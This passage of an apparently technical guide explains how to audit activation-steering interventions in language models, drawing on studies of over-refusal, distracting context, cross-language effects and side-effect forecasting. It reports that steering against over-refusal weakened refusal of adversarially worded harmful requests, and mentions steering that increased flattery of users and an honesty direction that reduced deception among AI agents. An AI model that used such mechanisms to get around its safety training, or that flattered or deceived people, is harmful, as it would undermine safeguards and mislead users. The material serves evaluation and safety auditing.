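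3. Try 10 to 20 strengths between zero and that limit, with more of them at the low end. Include negative strengths if the vector might favour one answer over the other, as it did in the syllogism sweep.
4. At each strength, measure efficacy on permitted prompts, and changed answers and KL divergence on forbidden ones, with the gate working normally. Then hold the gate open and measure knowledge, mathematics and coding separately. For a reasoning model, allow answers as long as those in real use.
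5. Break the results down by type of prompt. If one type needs twice the strength of another, adapt the strength to the input or build separate vectors, because no single setting will suit both.
6. Discard every strength that exceeds a limit once the margin of error is included. If steering turns 2.5% of answers from right to wrong and another 2.5% from wrong to right, the margin on the change in accuracy is about 1.4 points with 1,000 questions.
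7. Of the remaining strengths, choose the lowest that reaches the required efficacy. In the table of the two bounds, a target of 90% wanted behaviour would lead to a strength of 2, since doubling it gains little and costs much more.
8. Run the final test once, at that strength only. If it fails, improve the vector or the gate, or try fine-tuning, and use new test prompts for the next attempt.

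## Testing whether the forbidden region was left alone

An audit tests a finished intervention by comparing the modified model with the original on prompts and behaviours that the builders did not use for tuning, preferably under conditions they did not plan for. In published audits, many interventions passed ordinary tests but failed when the wording, the language or the behaviour being measured changed.

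### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three kinds:

- General specificity means that unrelated abilities, such as knowledge, mathematics and fluency, stay the same.
- Control specificity means that behaviour closely related to the target stays the same.
- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also stays the same under changed conditions.

The main case is over-refusal, in which a safety-trained model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The permitted region contains these requests, and the forbidden region contains harmful requests, which the model should still refuse.

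The researchers compared five methods on four models. Four add a vector: the difference in means, the weights of a linear probe, a vector trained to make the wanted answers more likely, and the one learned by ReFT-r1. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, computes one direction for false refusals and another for justified ones. It subtracts part of their overlap from the first direction, then removes the result from the model's activations.

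All five methods had some built-in protection for the forbidden region. For the four added vectors, the researchers included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of wanted behaviour. They also chose each steering strength to widen the gap between the shares of harmless and harmful requests that the model answered.

The table gives scores before and after steering, with a range across the five methods. The safety score is 1 minus the harmfulness score that a separate classifier gave the answers. The harmful requests in the last column include adversarial wording designed to get around safety training.

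| | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.88–0.94 | 0.97 → 0.87–0.98 | 0.55 → 0.25–0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.88–0.94 | 0.88 → 0.85–0.93 | 0.60 → 0.42–0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 0.84–1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87–0.96 | 0.92 → 0.77–0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.72–0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44–0.50 |

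Most methods preserved the general scores, and most preserved refusal of plainly harmful requests. But safety fell in every model when requests were worded adversarially. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by between 0.19 and 0.30 from a baseline of 0.55. The 2,500 prompts in the adversarial test combined only 25 wordings with 100 requests.

The protection did not prevent this loss of safety. When the researchers left the harmful requests out of the examples, the four added vectors lowered Llama 3.1 8B's adversarial safety by 0.27 to 0.32, only slightly more than before. Partial orthogonalisation, which is designed to separate the two kinds of refusal, lowered it by 0.25.

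### Why the plain test missed the damage

Goyal and Daumé found that at layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B, adversarial wording had moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests therefore also makes it more likely to answer the reworded harmful requests.

Plain requests are also a less sensitive test than adversarial ones. If steering lowers the log-odds of a safe answer by 1 on every harmful request, a request with a 97% chance of a safe answer drops to 92%, but one with a 55% chance drops to 31%. The difference-in-means results on Llama 3.1 8B roughly fit this pattern. Safety fell from 0.97 to 0.93 on plain requests and from 0.55 to 0.27 on adversarial ones, or by about 0.9 and 1.2 in log-odds. This calculation treats each average as one typical request, so it is only a rough guide. A uniform drop in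 log-odds can't explain the results on Gemma 2 2B, where safety rose on plain requests and fell on adversarial ones.

An audit should include prompts from the forbidden region on which the original model's decision is close. The auditor can find them by running a large pool of prompts from that region through the original model and keeping those where the top two answers have similar probabilities.

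### Failures without an attacker

In a second case, Goyal and Daumé steered the same models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The related behaviour was answering correctly from memory when no text was supplied. In the changed condition, the models received a text on a similar subject that did not answer the question. For example, if the question was who won a basketball championship in 1994, the text gave the winner for 1996.

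On Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the share of answers that followed the contradicting text from 0.35 to between 0.52 and 0.57. Accuracy without a text hardly changed with most methods, but accuracy with the distracting text fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25. On Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy with the distracting text fell from 0.25 to between 0.01 and 0.08. This case is closer to a reasoning shortcut than refusal is, and a distracting text can easily appear in ordinary use.

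Steering can also degrade responses more in languages other than the one used to build the vector. Yang and colleagues built steering vectors with English examples, then tested them on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma 2 2B, steering with the difference in means added about as much of the intended concept in the other languages as in English (0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2). But responses in the other languages lost more relevance to the instruction (0.61, compared with 0.27 in English) and more fluency (0.58, compared with 0.26). The loss of relevance was larger outside English for 11 of the 13 methods reported, which included prompting and fine-tuning.

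An intervention may also affect settings very different from its examples. Herbster and colleagues found that a single honesty direction reduced deception in a game between several AI agents. This is useful if the model should be honest everywhere, but it would be spillover if such games belonged to the forbidden region.

For the syllogism case, the auditor could choose these changed conditions in advance:

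- questions of fact that follow a complete argument
- the same questions in other languages
- questions late in a conversation about logic
- requests for a paragraph instead of one word

### Behaviours nobody meant to change

The forbidden region may include behaviours that seem unrelated to the target. *SteeringSafety*, first released in 2025 as SteeringControl, tests for these with 18 datasets covering refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral or political judgement. The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with five methods. Two methods remove a difference-in-means direction, and the others add a vector from a difference in means or from PCA. Each intervention aimed to suppress refusal or to reduce one of two kinds of hallucination or one of two kinds of bias, and the researchers then measured all the other behaviours.

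The benchmark summarises side effects in one number, which it calls entanglement:

entanglement = √[average of (steered score − original score)² over all datasets outside the target]

If the scores on three datasets change by 0, 0.03 and −0.30, the entanglement is 0.17. Squaring the changes prevents a gain on one dataset from cancelling a loss on another, but changes within a dataset can still cancel.

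Steering degraded social behaviours the most, by up to 76%. These include flattering the user, favouring particular brands and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Suppressing refusal also worsened judgements of everyday morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning scores changed little, so an audit limited to reasoning and knowledge would have missed most of these changes.

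The side effects appeared even though the researchers had discarded settings with a mean KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions, a limit 100 times looser than the 0.001 in the example specification. Removing the 0.1 limit often more than doubled entanglement. A CAST-style gate usually reduced entanglement and kept the intended effect, but it did poorly for bias. The gate probably opened too often because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold.

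A steering vector's side effects depend on the method used to compute it as well as on its target. In Llama 3.1 8B, a PCA vector meant to reduce unsupported claims also reduced contradictions of a supplied text, while a difference-in-means vector with the same purpose increased them. An audit of one vector therefore doesn't cover another with the same purpose.

### Why similar directions are a poor guide

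Predicting side effects from the vectors alone would save auditors a lot of work. A common shortcut is to compute the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the direction for a protected behaviour, and to treat a low value as a sign that steering is unlikely to change that behaviour.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 67 behaviours and three models in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered one behaviour at a time, at several strengths, and had a language model score every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between a third and a half of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

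Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, but side effects often are not. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, whereas steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases.

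The researchers' alternative estimates how a push changes on its way through the model. From ordinary, unsteered answers, they fit a matrix W that predicts activations a few layers after the edit from activations at the edited layer. They also train a probe r that recognises the protected behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for a steering vector v is

predicted effect = (Wv)·r

Suppose v is (2, 0), r is (−1, 3), and W turns v into (2, 1). The dot product of v and r is −2, which predicts that the behaviour will weaken. The forecast instead uses the dot product of (2, 1) and r, which is −2 + 3 = 1 and predicts that the behaviour will strengthen.

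For the largest predicted effects, the method got the direction right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size than a simple list of the behaviours that steering generally affects most. A forecast can therefore help an auditor decide what to test first, but the auditor still needs to run the test. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering on only 4 of 15 main behaviours.

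An audit of many behaviours will also produce false findings. If steering changed nothing, testing 66 other behaviours at the usual 5% level would still flag about three of them. Ong and colleagues used a standard correction that limits the expected share of flagged behaviours that are false findings.

### How steering varies from one input to the next

A steering vector can have a good average effect and still fail on many prompts. For example, if it raises the log-odds of the wanted answer by 2 on seven prompts out of ten and lowers them by 1 on the other three, the average gain is 1.1.

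Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this variation in Llama 2 7B Chat, using difference-in-means vectors and 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering helped on average for many behaviours, but it had no effect or the opposite effect on some individual questions.

Two measurements predicted which behaviours would respond reliably. One is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and each example pair's difference (the positive activation minus the negative one). In the two-number example from the first section, the animal pair and the plant pair both had a difference of (2, 0), so the agreement was perfect. If the differences had been (2, 2) and (2, −2), the steering vector would still have been (2, 0), but its cosine similarity with each difference would have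 been only 0.71.

The other measurement is how well the vector separates positive from negative examples. If the two groups' means are 4 apart along the vector, the groups hardly overlap when each has a spread of 1, but overlap a lot when each has a spread of 4. Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour well.

Both measurements compare one behaviour with another, so they don't identify the individual prompts on which a vector will fail. Rewriting the examples may not help either. Braun tried seven prompt formats. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed or fail on the same behaviours.

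### A diagnostic guide

When an audit finds a problem, the next step is to change one part of the intervention at a time. The table links each symptom to its most likely cause and a test that could confirm it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, broken text or lower mathematics scores when steering is on | Too much strength | Halve the strength, then try a random vector of the same length | Control of the intervention |
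| Many permitted answers are identical to the original model's | Gate misses | Hold the gate open and see whether those answers improve | Control of the intervention |
| Forbidden answers change, and the gate was open for them | False alarms | Compare gate scores for permitted and forbidden prompts, then move the threshold or retrain the gate | Activations |
| One particular unrelated behaviour changes steadily as strength rises | Entangled directions | Reverse the vector's sign and see whether the side effect reverses | Control of the intervention |
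| Permitted answers move in both directions although the gate is open | Unreliable vector | Measure directional agreement and separation | Activations |
| A fine-tuned model changes on prompts that resemble its training data | Spread from training | Test prompts in the training format but on other subjects, and rank failures by distance from the training activations | Outputs for the first test, activations for the second |
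| Failures cluster in one kind of prompt, and people disagree about its region | Badly drawn region | Have several people relabel those prompts without seeing the results | Prompts only |

Reversing the steering direction helps distinguish entanglement from excessive strength. A push that is too large usually does damage in both directions, whereas an entangled direction should raise an unrelated behaviour one way and lower it the other. Yang and colleagues used this test when weak steering improved some unrelated scores. Reversing the direction removed or reversed the gains, which suggested that the concepts were entangled.

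The auditor can often narrow the search further by checking the gate's log. Suppose the answers to 12 of 1,000 forbidden prompts change, and the limit is 4. If the gate opened on 15 of the prompts, including all 12, the problem is false alarms, and a higher threshold might solve it. If it opened on 300, the gate barely separates the regions and needs better examples or another layer. If it stayed shut on all 12, the steering vector can't have caused the changes, and the auditor should look for altered weights, a software error or ordinary variation between runs.

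Several causes can be present at once. For example, someone may have made the vector too strong to compensate for a gate that kept missing permitted prompts. So it is best to check the gate first, then the vector's direction, and adjust the strength last.

### What each check requires

An auditor needs the same access to the original model as to the steered one. If that access is limited to sending prompts and reading answers, the auditor can count changed answers, measure general capability and test under changed conditions. These tests are enough to find spillover but often not to explain it.

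KL divergence requires the probabilities of all next tokens from both models. Some online services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which gives an approximation. Gate scores, directional agreement, leakage checks for null-space edits and forecasts of side effects all require access to activations. Anyone who applies a steering vector already has this access and can share the measurements with an outside auditor.

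Invalid answers complicate even a check of outputs. *SteeringSafety* compared the probabilities of the two options on its political questions because about two thirds of Llama 3.1 8B's answers contained no valid choice. An audit should report invalid answers separately, since a change of format is also spillover but does not mean the model's opinion has changed.

### Repeating the audit after an update

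A steering vector and its gate are specific to one model's activation space. Any change to the weights, including further fine-tuning or compression, can alter what a direction represents and which prompts open the gate. After such a change, the engineer should rebuild or at least recheck the vector and gate, choose the steering strength again and repeat the full audit. A new system prompt, conversation format or language can shift the activations without changing the weights, so the engineer should retest the gate and check again for spillover. If the mix of requests changes, the engineer should draw a new random sample of forbidden prompts.

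After a model update, the test for spillover should compare the new model's answers in the forbidden region with and without the intervention. If 30 answers differ between the old steered model and the new steered one, the update itself may have caused most of those differences.

After an update, gate scores on a stored set of prompts provide a quick first check, because they need only one pass through the model and no text generation. If the scores shift a lot, the old threshold is out of date. The full audit is still needed even if they shift only a little, because later layers may respond differently to the same vector. None of the studies in this section repeated its tests after an update, so there is little evidence on how long an audit's results remain valid.
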